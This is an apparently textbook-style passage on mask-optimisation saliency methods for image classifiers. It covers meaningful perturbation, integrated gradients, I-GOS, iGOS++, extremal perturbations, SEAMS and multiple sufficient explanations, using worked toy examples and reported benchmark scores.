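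In the toy network, with zero as the replacement, removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ changes A's score from 3 to −3, 1 or 8. With $\lambda_1=1$ and no total variation term, the totals are −2, 2 and 9, against 3 for the untouched input. The best mask removes only $x_1$, so it is $(0,1,1)$, and the heatmap, which shows $1-M$, is $(1,0,0)$. The contrastive map of Excitation Backprop highlighted the same input, while the plain MWP map also gave a third of the credit to $x_2$. The mask keeps $x_2$ because removing $x_1$ already brings $h_1$ to zero, and removing $x_2$ as well would raise the score from −3 to −2. It also keeps $x_3$, which counts against A, and it would keep an input that had no effect, so a deletion mask does not distinguish between these two cases.

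The result depends on $\lambda_1$, the weight of the penalty on area. In the toy network, removing $x_1$ is worthwhile as long as $\lambda_1$ is below 6, and above 6 the best mask removes nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a later method, Extremal Perturbations, avoids this sensitivity by fixing the area in advance. The user then has to choose the area instead of $\lambda_1$.

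In a single row of pixels, the masks $(1,0,1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0,0,1)$ both remove two pixels, but the first has four jumps between neighbours and the second has two, so the second has half the total variation. Fong and Vedaldi raise each difference to the third power, which also favours soft edges, because a drop from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the penalty if it happens in one step and 0.25 if it happens in two equal steps. Even with a total variation penalty, masks with a free value at every pixel can come out diffuse or fragmented. *Extremal Contours* (2025) therefore optimises the outline of one smooth region, but a single connected region can't cover two separate objects without also covering the space between them.

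Fong and Vedaldi compared one of their masks with Excitation Backprop's contrastive map on a photograph of a truck. The contrastive map highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised GoogleNet's probability for the class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box suggested by their own mask lowered the probability sharply. This is one image, chosen by the inventors of the competing method, but it shows that a sensible-looking map can fail a direct test.

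### Masks that disrupt the image

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. A mask search also edits an image to lower a class score, so it can end up creating an adversarial example. For a photograph of a cup, Fong and Vedaldi's search produced a mask with structured swirls along the rim. For a picture containing a pole, the mask left the pole untouched and had sharp artificial shapes in the sky. Both masks lowered the scores, but we can learn little from them about how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

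Fong and Vedaldi remedy this by making it hard for a mask to depend on fine detail. They optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarge it to the size of the image and blur it. They also penalise total variation in the mask, and they shift the image randomly by a few pixels during the search so that the mask has to work in slightly different positions.

The baseline image also matters. A region filled with black or grey has hard borders, which a network may treat as features. A strongly blurred copy of the photograph avoids this. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the team that developed I-GOS, warns that some earlier work blurred too little, so the network could still recognise the class. The team checks that the network's confidence on the blurred image is close to zero. The choice of baseline also depends on the network. *Model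 Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) found that ResNets seem to treat a plain-coloured image as uninformative, whereas a vision transformer often seemed to associate a plain background with specific classes.

### Where a plain search gets stuck

Fong and Vedaldi minimise the objective by gradient descent, repeatedly computing how the total changes with each mask value and moving every value a small step in the direction that lowers it. In the toy network, the gradient of A's score with respect to the mask at $(1,1,1)$ is $(6,2,-5)$, the same as the gradient multiplied by the input. The area penalty subtracts 1 from each entry, which gives $(5,1,-6)$. A step of size 0.2 lowers $m_1$ to 0 and $m_2$ to 0.8, while $m_3$ stays at its limit of 1. At this mask $h_1$ is zero, so $x_2$ feeds only $h_2$, which lowers A's score. The gradient for $m_2$ therefore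 changes sign, and the next step begins to restore $x_2$. A single gradient would have marked $x_2$ as evidence for A.

Repeating the step doesn't help if the gradient is zero at the start. Suppose a region contributes $\min(1,2m)$ to the score, where $m$ is its mask value. Half of the region's content is then enough for the full contribution, as may happen when an object shows the same feature several times. At $m=1$ the gradient of the score is zero and the area penalty pushes $m$ upwards, so $m$ stays at 1, although removing the region entirely would reduce its contribution from 1 to 0.

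Qi and colleagues think that plain mask search often ends in a local optimum, a point from which every small move makes the result worse even though a better point lies further away. In a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, the search highlighted a person instead of the boat, and in a photograph of an impala it highlighted grass.

The starting point therefore matters. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, tried starting masks with every value at 0, 0.5 or 1, and masks with random values. The best start was a blurred disc in the middle of the image, the smallest that lowered the score by 99% of the difference between the scores of the original and the fully blurred image. The search then starts with the evidence for the class already blurred, and mainly uncovers regions that don't need to be blurred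 to keep the score low. In the example above it would start at $m=0$, beyond the flat stretch. But a central disc suits photographs with the object in the middle. When no disc was large enough, the search started from a completely blurred image.

### Integrated gradients

I-GOS handles flat stretches by borrowing from a heatmap method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*) designed for the same problem. Their example is a network with one input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would attribute none of the output to the input.

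Integrated gradients add up the gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the input. For input $i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(\tilde x+\alpha(x-\tilde x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the input a credit of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the credits of all inputs add up to the score at the image minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the toy network the credits for A are $(6,2,-5)$, which add up to 3. They equal the gradient times the input because the toy network has no biases, so its gradient stays the same from zero to the input.

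A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking this by adding up the credits. They also advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal of its own. An adversarial image can score near zero for "elephant" and still be full of structure that would appear in the map.

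They support the method with axioms, properties that they think any division of credit should have. One is implementation invariance, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same map, even if they compute that output differently. Excitation Backprop does not satisfy this. Suppose we add two units to the toy network that both copy $x_3$, and connect one to A with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. Their contributions to A always cancel, so no score changes for any input, but $x_3$ receives a seventh of the credit in A's MWP map instead of none.

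Three further axioms are completeness, linearity (the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps) and zero credit for inputs that don't affect the function. Only methods that integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input always satisfy all four. The straight path is the only one that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. One can also average over several paths, which can give different answers. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero, the straight path gives all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging over the two orders of switching on the inputs gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

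Integrated gradients have a practical weakness as heatmaps, which the axioms do not prevent. Each pixel's credit includes the factor $x_i-\tilde x_i$, so the brightest and darkest pixels tend to stand out when the baseline is grey. Qi and colleagues found that the maps were diffuse and highlighted many pixels that had little to do with the class.

### From heatmap to search direction

Qi and colleagues use the averaged gradients to decide the direction in which to update the mask. Unlike most optimisation problems, this one has at least one known point where the class score is very low, namely the baseline image, where $M=0$. The area penalty makes that point unacceptable as an answer, but the point can still guide the search. An ordinary gradient reflects only the slope at the current mask, whereas gradients averaged along the path to the baseline reflect how the score changes further along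 it. Qi and colleagues speculate that moving towards the baseline, while the penalties hold the mask back, leads to better masks than following the local slope.

With $n$ points on the path, usually 20, the averaged gradient is

$$G(M)=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c\big(\Phi(\tfrac sn M)\big)}{\partial M}.$$

Each term uses an image whose mask is multiplied by $s/n$. At $s=1$ the baseline almost completely replaces the original image, and at $s=n$ the result is the current masked image. Because the derivative is with respect to $M$, the chain rule multiplies each term by $s/n$, so images near the baseline count for less than they would in the original integrated gradients.

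For the region with the score $\min(1,2m)$, the slope is 2 below a mask value of ½ and 0 above it. At $m=1$, only the images in the lower half of the path contribute, and the average tends to

$$\int_0^{1/2}2s\,ds=0.25$$

as the number of points grows. The value is positive, so lowering $m$ is now the downhill direction and the mask moves. The pull becomes stronger as it does so, reaching about 0.39 at $m=0.8$ and 1 at $m=0.5$.

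The baseline need not give the lowest class score. In the toy network, the zero input gives A a score of 0, but removing only $x_1$ gives −3. Qi and colleagues accept this and claim only that a baseline near the optimum can help. Averaging the gradients does not change the direction in the toy network, because A's gradient is constant along the path and $G$ is about half of it.

### The algorithm

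I-GOS starts with a mask of ones, the untouched image, and repeats the following steps.

1. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, if its resolution is lower.
2. Make 20 faded versions of the masked image, adding different random noise to the photograph each time, and average the gradients of the class score to get $G(M)$.
3. Add the ordinary gradients of the area charge and of total variation. The sum is the total gradient $T$.
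4. Find a step size $\alpha$ by the line search described below.
5. Replace $M$ by $M-\alpha T$, and set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

The noise and the enlargement are both meant to prevent adversarial masks. A mask that works only because of an exact arrangement of pixel values loses its effect when the noise changes, and a coarse mask cannot contain such an arrangement. Qi and colleagues also wanted masks at the full resolution of 224 by 224, where only noise and total variation keep a mask natural.

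A line search tries a large step first and shrinks it by a constant factor until the step brings a sufficient improvement. The standard test, the Armijo condition, compares the actual change in the objective with the change that its gradient predicts. That test assumes a direction that leads downhill, and $-T$ may not do so. Qi and colleagues therefore put $T$ in the place of the true gradient and require

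$$F(M-\alpha T)-F(M)\le-\alpha\beta\,\lVert T\rVert^2,\qquad\beta=0.0001.$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so a step that passes the test cannot increase the total. If no step passes before $\alpha$ reaches a lower limit, the method takes the smallest step anyway.

The single region again shows why the first step must be large. With an area charge of 0.05, the total is 1 at $m=1$ and $T=0.25-0.05=0.2$. A step size of 1 moves the mask to 0.8, where the score is still 1 and the total has risen to 1.01, so the test fails. A step size of 5 crosses the flat stretch in one jump and moves the mask to 0, where the total is 0.05, so the test succeeds. A search that always used a step size of 1, without any test, would also reach 0, after passing through 0.8 and about 0.46.

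Qi and colleagues usually needed 10 to 20 rounds. Users of the public code, *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)* by Lawsonty, khorrams and mingqiJ, can replace the line search with Nesterov's accelerated gradient, which carries some of the momentum of earlier steps into the next one.

On a photograph of a trailer truck, the resulting map concentrated on the wheels. Replacing the highest-ranked 8% of the image lowered the class probability from 99.7% to 14.3% in VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16. Revealing only the top 3.1% on a blurred background gave 86.2%. In other images, far more had to be removed to lower the probability than revealed to raise it. For a traffic light, ResNet50 reached 95.1% with 1.3% of the image revealed, but its probability was still 18.7% after 23.5% was removed. Redundant evidence, as in the earlier example of the two dogs, would explain the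 difference.

### What the method minimises

Qi and colleagues do not prove that I-GOS converges. They report that it never diverged in their experiments but sometimes stopped at a local optimum. Their one theoretical result concerns quadratic functions with bowl-shaped graphs. If the baseline lies at the bottom of the bowl, the average gradient along the path equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by a constant, which is 0.525 for 20 points. I-GOS then moves in the same direction as ordinary gradient descent, but the class scores of deep networks are far from quadratic.

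They also remark that the method is no longer a conventional optimisation problem, since it mixes two kinds of gradient. The 2021 retrospective gives a simpler reading, in which I-GOS lowers the score of many images at once, each a different blend of the photograph and the baseline with the same mask applied. In symbols, it minimises

$$J(M)=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}S_c\big(\Phi(\tfrac snM)\big)+\lambda_1\sum_u(1-m_u)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M).$$

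Apart from the noise, the gradient of $J$ is the total gradient $T$, so the direction can be read as an ordinary downhill direction for $J$ instead of the original objective. The original line search does not quite fit this reading, because it tests only the score of the masked image. *iGOS++* (2020), the successor that also requires the highlighted pixels to preserve the class, changes the line search to match.

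Averaging the score removes some local optima but not all of them. For the single region, the averaged score is $1-\frac{1}{4m}$ when $m$ is above ½ and $m$ when it is below, so the stretch that was flat now slopes gently. At $m=1$ the slope is 0.25, which outweighs an area penalty of 0.05 but not one of 0.5. With the larger penalty the mask stays at $m=1$, even though removing the region would cut the original total from 1 to 0.5.

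In networks like the toy network, without biases and with a zero baseline, fading the mask by half halves the score. The averaged score is then about half the score of the masked image, so the same $\lambda_1$ has about twice as much weight as in a plain search. A fair comparison of the two methods has to try several values of $\lambda_1$.

### Evidence for the design

Qi and colleagues compared I-GOS with plain mask search on VGG19, using masks of 28 by 28 values. They set $\lambda_1$ to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with $\lambda_2$ always twenty times as large, and measured the total loss, which is the value of the objective at the end of the search. I-GOS reached losses of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.61, and plain mask search reached 0.33, 0.49 and 0.68. Both methods are meant to minimize the same objective, so I-GOS found a better solution at each setting.

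They also removed parts of I-GOS one at a time and computed deletion and insertion scores. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed from the image, starting with the top-ranked ones, and lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as pixels are added to a blurred image in the same order, and higher is better. An adversarial mask typically does well on deletion and badly on insertion, because the pixels it marks can disrupt the image without containing the evidence for the class.

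| Version (VGG19) | Deletion, 224×224 | Insertion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| Without total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| Without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| Fixed step size of 1 | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |

The adversarial pattern is clearest when total variation is left out. The deletion score improves slightly, but the insertion score falls sharply, especially at full resolution. The noise matters greatly at full resolution but hardly at all at 28 by 28, where the coarse mask already has the same effect. The line search helps slightly at both resolutions.

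In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the full-resolution map made with noise traced the whole length of the animal's thin legs. The map made without noise was more broken up. It also succeeded at deletion, but its insertion score was worse, and it did not show what the network needs to recognize the animal. Qi and colleagues suspect that interrupting each leg was already enough to lower the network's confidence, so marking the rest was unnecessary.

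None of these versions replaces the averaged gradient with an ordinary one while leaving everything else unchanged, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging that the method is named after. At full resolution, the version without noise did no better overall than plain mask search, which scored 0.048 on deletion and 0.416 on insertion, so much of the gain there seems to come from the noise. At 28 by 28, the version without noise still did better than plain mask search. Together with the lower final loss, this makes it likely that the averaged gradient helps, but how much is unknown.

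I-GOS was also faster than plain mask search and RISE. In a 2020 test with ResNet50 on one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, a full-resolution map took about 6 seconds with I-GOS, 17 with plain mask search and 62 with RISE. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients took less than a second. RISE needs no gradients. It covers the image with thousands of random masks (8,000 in this test) and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. I-GOS stopped after at most 15 rounds and plain mask search after at most 500, but the difference in work is smaller than the difference in rounds, because each round of I-GOS computes 20 gradients and then tries out several steps. The 2026 method of Trędowicz and colleagues still runs for 2,000 iterations per image. It looks for sufficient pixels and works on vision transformers as well as newer convolutional networks.

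### Where the search fails

At very low resolution, a direct search can do better than gradients. The I-GOS team divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into grids of 7 by 7 patches and used beam search, which builds up sets of patches and keeps several of the best at each step. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that for about 80% of the images, beam search found a set covering at most a fifth of the picture that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. I-GOS and Grad-CAM did significantly worse. The test somewhat favours beam search, because it measures whether a region is enough to preserve the network's confidence, whereas I-GOS looks for regions whose removal lowers the class score. The team nevertheless attributes the gap to the many local optima in the problem. Searching over combinations is practical with 49 patches but not at 224 by 224, where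 the team still recommends optimisation.

I-GOS also works poorly when the network gives the class a probability below 0.01 or when its prediction is wrong. Qi and colleagues show one failure in which the search found an adversarial mask, and revealing the highlighted pixels had no effect on the class probability until almost the entire image was restored. They had a similar problem on two other photograph collections, where the network gave some labelled objects very low scores. Plain mask search had this problem too.

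XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a guide for users of an explainable-AI toolkit, repeats the warning and attributes the problem to the path between image and baseline. Completeness may explain this. If the network's output for the class is hardly higher on the photograph than on the blur, the credits along the path add up to almost zero, and the penalties for area and roughness outweigh whatever direction the credits still give the search. The guide also recommends the method to developers who want to find errors in their data, which is awkward because those developers often want to explain wrong predictions.

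## Masks that must also preserve the class

A full-resolution I-GOS mask for a tiger beetle marked only scattered points along its long, thin legs, like the broken-up map of the daddy longlegs. Removing these points stopped the network from recognising the beetle. But showing only these points gave a very low class probability, because they did not include a complete leg.

In *iGOS++*, Khorram, Lawson and Li describe the problem and propose a method of the same name that adds a requirement. Removing the marked pixels must still lower the class score, and revealing only those pixels must restore it. On the beetle photograph, the new mask covered whole legs, and 6% of the pixels were enough for a class probability of 99.2%.

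### Two masks and their product

iGOS++ searches for a deletion mask $M_x$ and an insertion mask $M_y$ at the same time. Its answer is their product, $M_{xy}=M_x\odot M_y$. As in I-GOS, a value of 1 leaves a pixel alone and a value of 0 marks it as important, so the product marks every pixel that either mask marks. With $\Phi(M)$ for the photograph without the marked pixels, $\Phi(1-M)$ is the blurred baseline with only the marked pixels revealed. The search minimises

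$$S_c(\Phi(M_x))-S_c(\Phi(1-M_y))+S_c(\Phi(M_{xy}))-S_c(\Phi(1-M_{xy}))+\lambda_1\sum_u(1-m_u)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{BTV}(M_{xy}),$$

where $m_u$ are the values of $M_{xy}$ and BTV is a smoothness penalty, explained below. The toy network shows what the four score terms do. With zero as the replacement, $\lambda_1=1$ and no smoothness penalty, the best masks of zeros and ones are $M_x=(0,1,1)$ and $M_y=(0,0,1)$, and their product is $(0,0,1)$.

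| Term | Inputs the network receives | Value for class A |
|---|---|---|
| $S_c(\Phi(M_x))$ | $x_2, x_3$ | −3 |
| $-S_c(\Phi(1-M_y))$ | $x_1, x_2$ | −8 |
| $S_c(\Phi(M_{xy}))$ | $x_3$ | −2 |
| $-S_c(\Phi(1-M_{xy}))$ | $x_1, x_2$ | −8 |

The terms add up to −21, and the penalty for marking two inputs raises the total to −19. Marking only $x_1$, as I-GOS does, would give −17. Adding $x_2$ to the deletion mask still has no benefit, but revealing $x_2$ together with $x_1$ raises A's score from 6 to 8, so the insertion mask includes it.

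Khorram and colleagues tested a simpler method on ResNet50 that keeps one mask and adds an insertion term to the I-GOS objective. With masks of 28 by 28 values, it did worse than plain I-GOS on both tests, with a deletion score of 0.204 against 0.106 and an insertion score of 0.510 against 0.599. At full resolution it did slightly better than I-GOS on both, so their conclusion that it is the worst option holds only for the coarser masks. The simpler method minimises the combined deletion and insertion loss, but iGOS++ always reached a lower value over 500 images and four penalty settings, for example −0.65 against −0.37.

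At full resolution, the deletion mask alone had a deletion score of 0.027 but an insertion score of only 0.501, which is the adversarial pattern again. The insertion mask, which tends to be smoother and more compact, scored 0.059 and 0.718. The product of the two masks scored 0.033 and 0.726, so it kept most of the advantage of each. All four score terms use averaged gradients, as in I-GOS, but for the insertion terms the path leads towards the original photograph, where the class score is high.

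### A smoothness penalty that follows the picture

Ordinary total variation penalises a jump in the mask wherever it occurs, even at the outline of an object, where a jump makes sense. iGOS++ replaces it with bilateral total variation,

$$\mathrm{BTV}(M)=\sum_u e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla M(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta,$$

in which $\nabla M(u)$ is the change in the mask at pixel $u$ and $\nabla I(u)$ the change in the image. The exponential is 1 where neighbouring pixels have the same colour and falls towards 0 where they differ. A mask therefore pays the full price for a jump in the middle of a uniform surface and almost nothing for one along an edge.

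Khorram and colleagues set $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.01$. The weight is about 0.37 when neighbouring pixel values differ by 0.01 and below 0.02 when they differ by 0.02, so the penalty acts mainly on nearly uniform patches and hardly at all on strongly textured ones. Removing it still made a clear difference on ResNet50, improving the full-resolution deletion score from 0.033 to 0.025 but lowering the insertion score from 0.726 to 0.674.

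### Gains over I-GOS

The main comparison used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks.

| Network and mask size | Deletion, I-GOS | Deletion, iGOS++ | Insertion, I-GOS | Insertion, iGOS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 7×7 | 0.161 | 0.181 | 0.663 | 0.733 |
| ResNet50, 28×28 | 0.106 | 0.093 | 0.599 | 0.728 |
| ResNet50, 224×224 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.585 | 0.726 |
| VGG19, 14×14 | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
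| VGG19, 28×28 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.570 | 0.707 |
| VGG19, 224×224 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.654 |

Insertion improved in every row. Deletion improved in four, stayed almost the same in one and got worse in one. The gain in insertion is expected, because iGOS++ optimises nearly the same quantity, so it shows that the search works but is weaker evidence that the maps are right in any other sense. It is more telling that on ResNet50 the insertion score of iGOS++ hardly falls from the coarsest masks to the finest, while that of I-GOS falls by 0.08. Fine masks are the most prone to adversarial solutions, and they are also the most useful for small details, such as the printed letters that a chest X-ray classifier turned out to rely on.

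The extra terms make iGOS++ slower. A full-resolution map took about 12 seconds on a 1080Ti graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for an improved version of the I-GOS code. Like I-GOS, iGOS++ also works poorly on wrong or uncertain predictions. Khorram and colleagues altered four photographs imperceptibly so that VGG19 classified them as "Persian cat", then generated maps for that class. The maps made no sense, and the class probability recovered only after nearly all the pixels were restored. An insertion curve that stays flat until the end therefore suggests that a map does not show real evidence.

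### Fixing the area in advance

All these objectives add up unlike things: a class score, an area and a measure of roughness. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that nobody can say what the resulting compromise means, and that masks made with different weights are hard to compare. They let the user choose the area $a$, as a fraction of the image, and look for the mask of that area that gives the highest class score:

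$$m_a=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\text{area}(m)=a,\ m\ \text{smooth}}S_c(m\otimes x),\qquad a^*=\min\{a:S_c(m_a\otimes x)\ge S_c(x)\}.$$

$m\otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred, and a mask value of 1 means that a pixel is kept and important. The second formula gives the smallest area that scores at least as high as the whole photograph. In the toy network, the best single input is $x_1$, which scores 6. The best pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, scores 8, and all three inputs together score 3. Since one input scores higher than all three, $a^*$ is one third.

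Fong and colleagues hold the area fixed by sorting the mask's values and penalising their squared differences from a list with the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. If a four-pixel mask should cover half the image, the target is $(0,0,1,1)$. The sorted values $(0.1,0.2,0.8,0.9)$ give a sum of squared differences of 0.1. Four values of 0.5 have the right total area but give 1.0. The penalty therefore also pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1. It is weighted so heavily that the exact weight hardly affects the result.

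Fong and colleagues build smoothness into the mask rather than adding another penalty. They give each pixel the largest of the nearby values, after reducing each value according to its distance. A value of 1 therefore stays 1, and the mask can't change faster than the distance weighting allows. Averaging neighbouring values would also smooth the mask, but it would turn isolated 1s into greys.

Fong and colleagues computed masks for six areas from 5% to 80% of the image. For a porcupine, the best 15% scored higher than the full photograph, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Below $a^*$, the score rose steadily with the area in 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. This test is easy to pass when $a^*$ is 5% or 10%, because at most one of the tested areas is then smaller. They also interpret $a^*$ as a guarantee that no smaller mask would do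 as well. That holds only for masks in their smooth family, and only if the search found the best one at each size. Even then, a mask with an area between $a^*$ and the next smaller tested area might do as well, and the gaps between tested areas are as wide as 20% of the image.

The search for each area runs separately, so the best 5% need not lie inside the best 10%. Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, avoid this by optimising a single ranking of all pixels. They cut the ranking at 20 levels, which gives nested masks from empty to full, and add up the scores of the 20 masked images. This removes the need to choose an area, but the method assumes that a region that matters by itself also matters when more of the image is visible.

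### Keeping an output unchanged

Trędowicz and colleagues published SEAMS in July 2026. It looks for a small region that preserves a chosen output of the network, rather than one that raises a class score as far as possible. The output can be a class probability, the list of numbers the network uses to summarise the whole image, or the lists for all the separate patches. The search minimises the squared difference between the outputs for the original photograph and a masked version. Like extremal perturbations, SEAMS uses 1 for pixels kept as evidence. I-GOS and iGOS++ masks use values near 0 for evidence, so one type of mask has to be inverted before they can be compared with SEAMS masks.

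The size of the region is a number that the search learns along with the mask. Each pixel $u$ has an unrestricted value $\ell_u$, which the softplus function, $\log(1+e^{\ell_u})$, turns into a positive number $v_u$. The mask is then

$$M_u=\min\!\Big(1,\ \alpha\,\frac{v_u}{\operatorname{mean}(v)}\Big).$$

The budget $\alpha$ starts at 0.25, and the objective includes a penalty of $2\alpha$. For example, four pixels with $v=(6,1,0.5,0.5)$ have a mean of 2. At $\alpha=0.25$ their mask is $(0.75,0.125,0.0625,0.0625)$, which averages 0.25. If the first value rises to 14, the mean becomes 4 and the other three mask values are halved. The pixels thus share a fixed total, and in practice most mask values end up near 0 or 1. At $\alpha=0.5$ the first pixel's original value would give 1.5, which the formula caps at 1, so the mask averages only 0.375. The budget is therefore an upper limit on how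 much of the image the mask keeps. When the target was a class probability, the average budget over ten images was below 2% on both of the small networks in the main comparison.

What fills the rest of the image matters as much as the mask. SEAMS mixes three pictures:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x+D\odot x_{\text{dist}}+N\odot x_{\text{blur}},\qquad D=\min(1-M,\alpha),\quad N=1-M-D.$$

The mixed image combines the original photograph, a distractor $x_{\text{dist}}$ and a strongly blurred copy. The distractor is the same photograph after heavy rotation, swirling, recolouring and cutting. With a budget of 0.25, a discarded pixel is a quarter distractor and three quarters blur. The blur keeps the rough layout of the scene, and the distractor stops the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. The search draws four new distractors at every step. It also crops, turns and recolours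 the mixed image at random, so the kept region has to work under all of these changes.

A region that passes is sufficient only in combination with the blur that fills the rest of the image. Across ten masked photographs, the average class probability was 0.93 with blur in the gaps and 0.68 with plain grey. For a coucal, a bird related to the cuckoo, the probability was 1.00 with blur and 0.26 with grey.

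Trędowicz and colleagues also checked whether repeated searches find the same region. They ran SEAMS with five random seeds on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, and on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern convolutional network. For a class probability, masks from different seeds on the same network had a correlation of about 0.84. The seeds change only the random distractors, blurs and crops. Every run starts from the same uniform mask, so the result gives little evidence about other starting points. Masks from the two different networks had a correlation of only about 0.27. After thresholding at 0.5, the pixels that both networks' masks kept made up 13% of those that either kept, compared with about 60% for two runs on the same network.

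A correlation of 0.27 is very low, similar to the 0.28 found in a separate check between masks from a trained network and from a copy with random weights. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence. Alternatively, both networks may be able to use either region, and each search settles on one of them. A transfer test gives this some support, because the transformer's regions helped ConvNeXt-Tiny more than randomly scattered pixels did. ConvNeXt-Tiny saw only a tenth of each photograph, with the gaps filled by interpolation. It gave the class an average probability of 68% when the pixels came from its own masks, 54% when they came from the transformer's masks and 44% when they were scattered at random.

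### Images with several sufficient regions

The same ambiguity arises within a single network when a photograph contains several objects of one kind. In a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, SEAMS usually marks only one object or a few, because one is enough to keep the output unchanged. Qi and colleagues had earlier found a less obvious case while developing I-GOS. In a photograph of a school bus, a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the bus, yet removing that patch hardly lowered its confidence, so the network must have had another way of recognising the bus.

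Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, set out to count such cases, using the beam search on a 7 by 7 grid that the previous section mentioned. They call a set of patches $N$ a minimal sufficient explanation if

$$P_c(N)\ge 0.9\,P_c(x)$$

and no smaller set inside $N$ passes the same test. The toy network has two such sets for class A. Its probability for A is 0.88 with all inputs, almost 1 with $x_1$ alone and again 0.88 with $x_2$ alone, so either input is sufficient and the two sets don't overlap.

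The search begins with, say, the 15 patches that an ordinary heatmap ranks highest. It pairs each of these with each of the 15 next-ranked patches, runs the network on all the pairs and keeps the best 15. It then extends those pairs to triples, and so on until the sets reach 90% of the original confidence.

The earlier figure comes from running this search on VGG, where about 80% of images had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or a fifth of their area. With patches selected using Grad-CAM or I-GOS, ten were enough for only about 50% of images. The team's later retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, gives the sample size as 5,000 ImageNet images, while the original paper gives 50,000. The retrospective also reports that about 30% of the images had more than one sufficient region, if two regions are allowed to share one patch.

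That 30% is a rough figure. The original paper reports an average of about two regions per image without overlap and five when regions may share one patch. These averages are hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which 79% of images had exactly one region without overlap. The count also depends on how many candidates the search keeps. With one shared patch allowed, the proportion of images with a single region fell from 65% to 59% when the search kept 15 candidates at each step instead of three. A wider search or a finer grid might well find more regions.

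The 90% criterion can accept a set of patches for which the network favours a different class. If a network gives the class a probability of only 0.3, a set that yields 0.27 passes, even if another class gets 0.6. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) raises this objection and instead requires that the class remain the top prediction, though it accepts sets for which the network's confidence is very low. The paper compares 15 networks on the same images. The average sufficient set ranged from 5% of the image, for a large ConvNeXt model, to 25%, for an older Inception network. For a photograph of a seashell, one ResNet's set shared no pixels with another network's. For all 15 networks, the sets were larger for misclassified images. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes may partly measure how well each network handles heavily masked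 images.

Newer networks also differ in how they combine patches. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran the same beam search on 13 networks and then removed patches one at a time from each sufficient set. They counted how many of the remaining subsets still gave at least half the original confidence. ResNet50 had about 300 such subsets per image, and Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300. Jiang and colleagues call ResNet50's behaviour disjunctive, because any of several small combinations of patches is sufficient but confidence drops quickly when one is incomplete. They call Swin-T's behaviour compositional, because evidence from many patches adds up and losing a few does little harm. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was also compositional, while transformers that had learned from a convolutional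 teacher were disjunctive. In further experiments, the type of normalisation had the largest effect, and batch normalisation made networks less compositional.

### What a single heatmap leaves out

A heatmap gives each pixel one number, so when it highlights two patches equally, it can't show whether the network needs both or whether either is enough. A preservation mask shows one sufficient region and leaves the alternatives blank, so a blank area isn't evidence that the network ignores it. The I-GOS team's retrospective concludes that a single heatmap is likely to mislead when an image has several explanations.

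If adding patches never lowers the class probability, a deletion mask has to remove part of every sufficient region, as with the two dogs. It doesn't have to cover any region completely, because removing one patch may be enough to make a region insufficient, which fits the scattered marks on the beetle. The condition fails in the toy network, where $x_2$ alone is sufficient but removing only $x_1$ changes the prediction to B.

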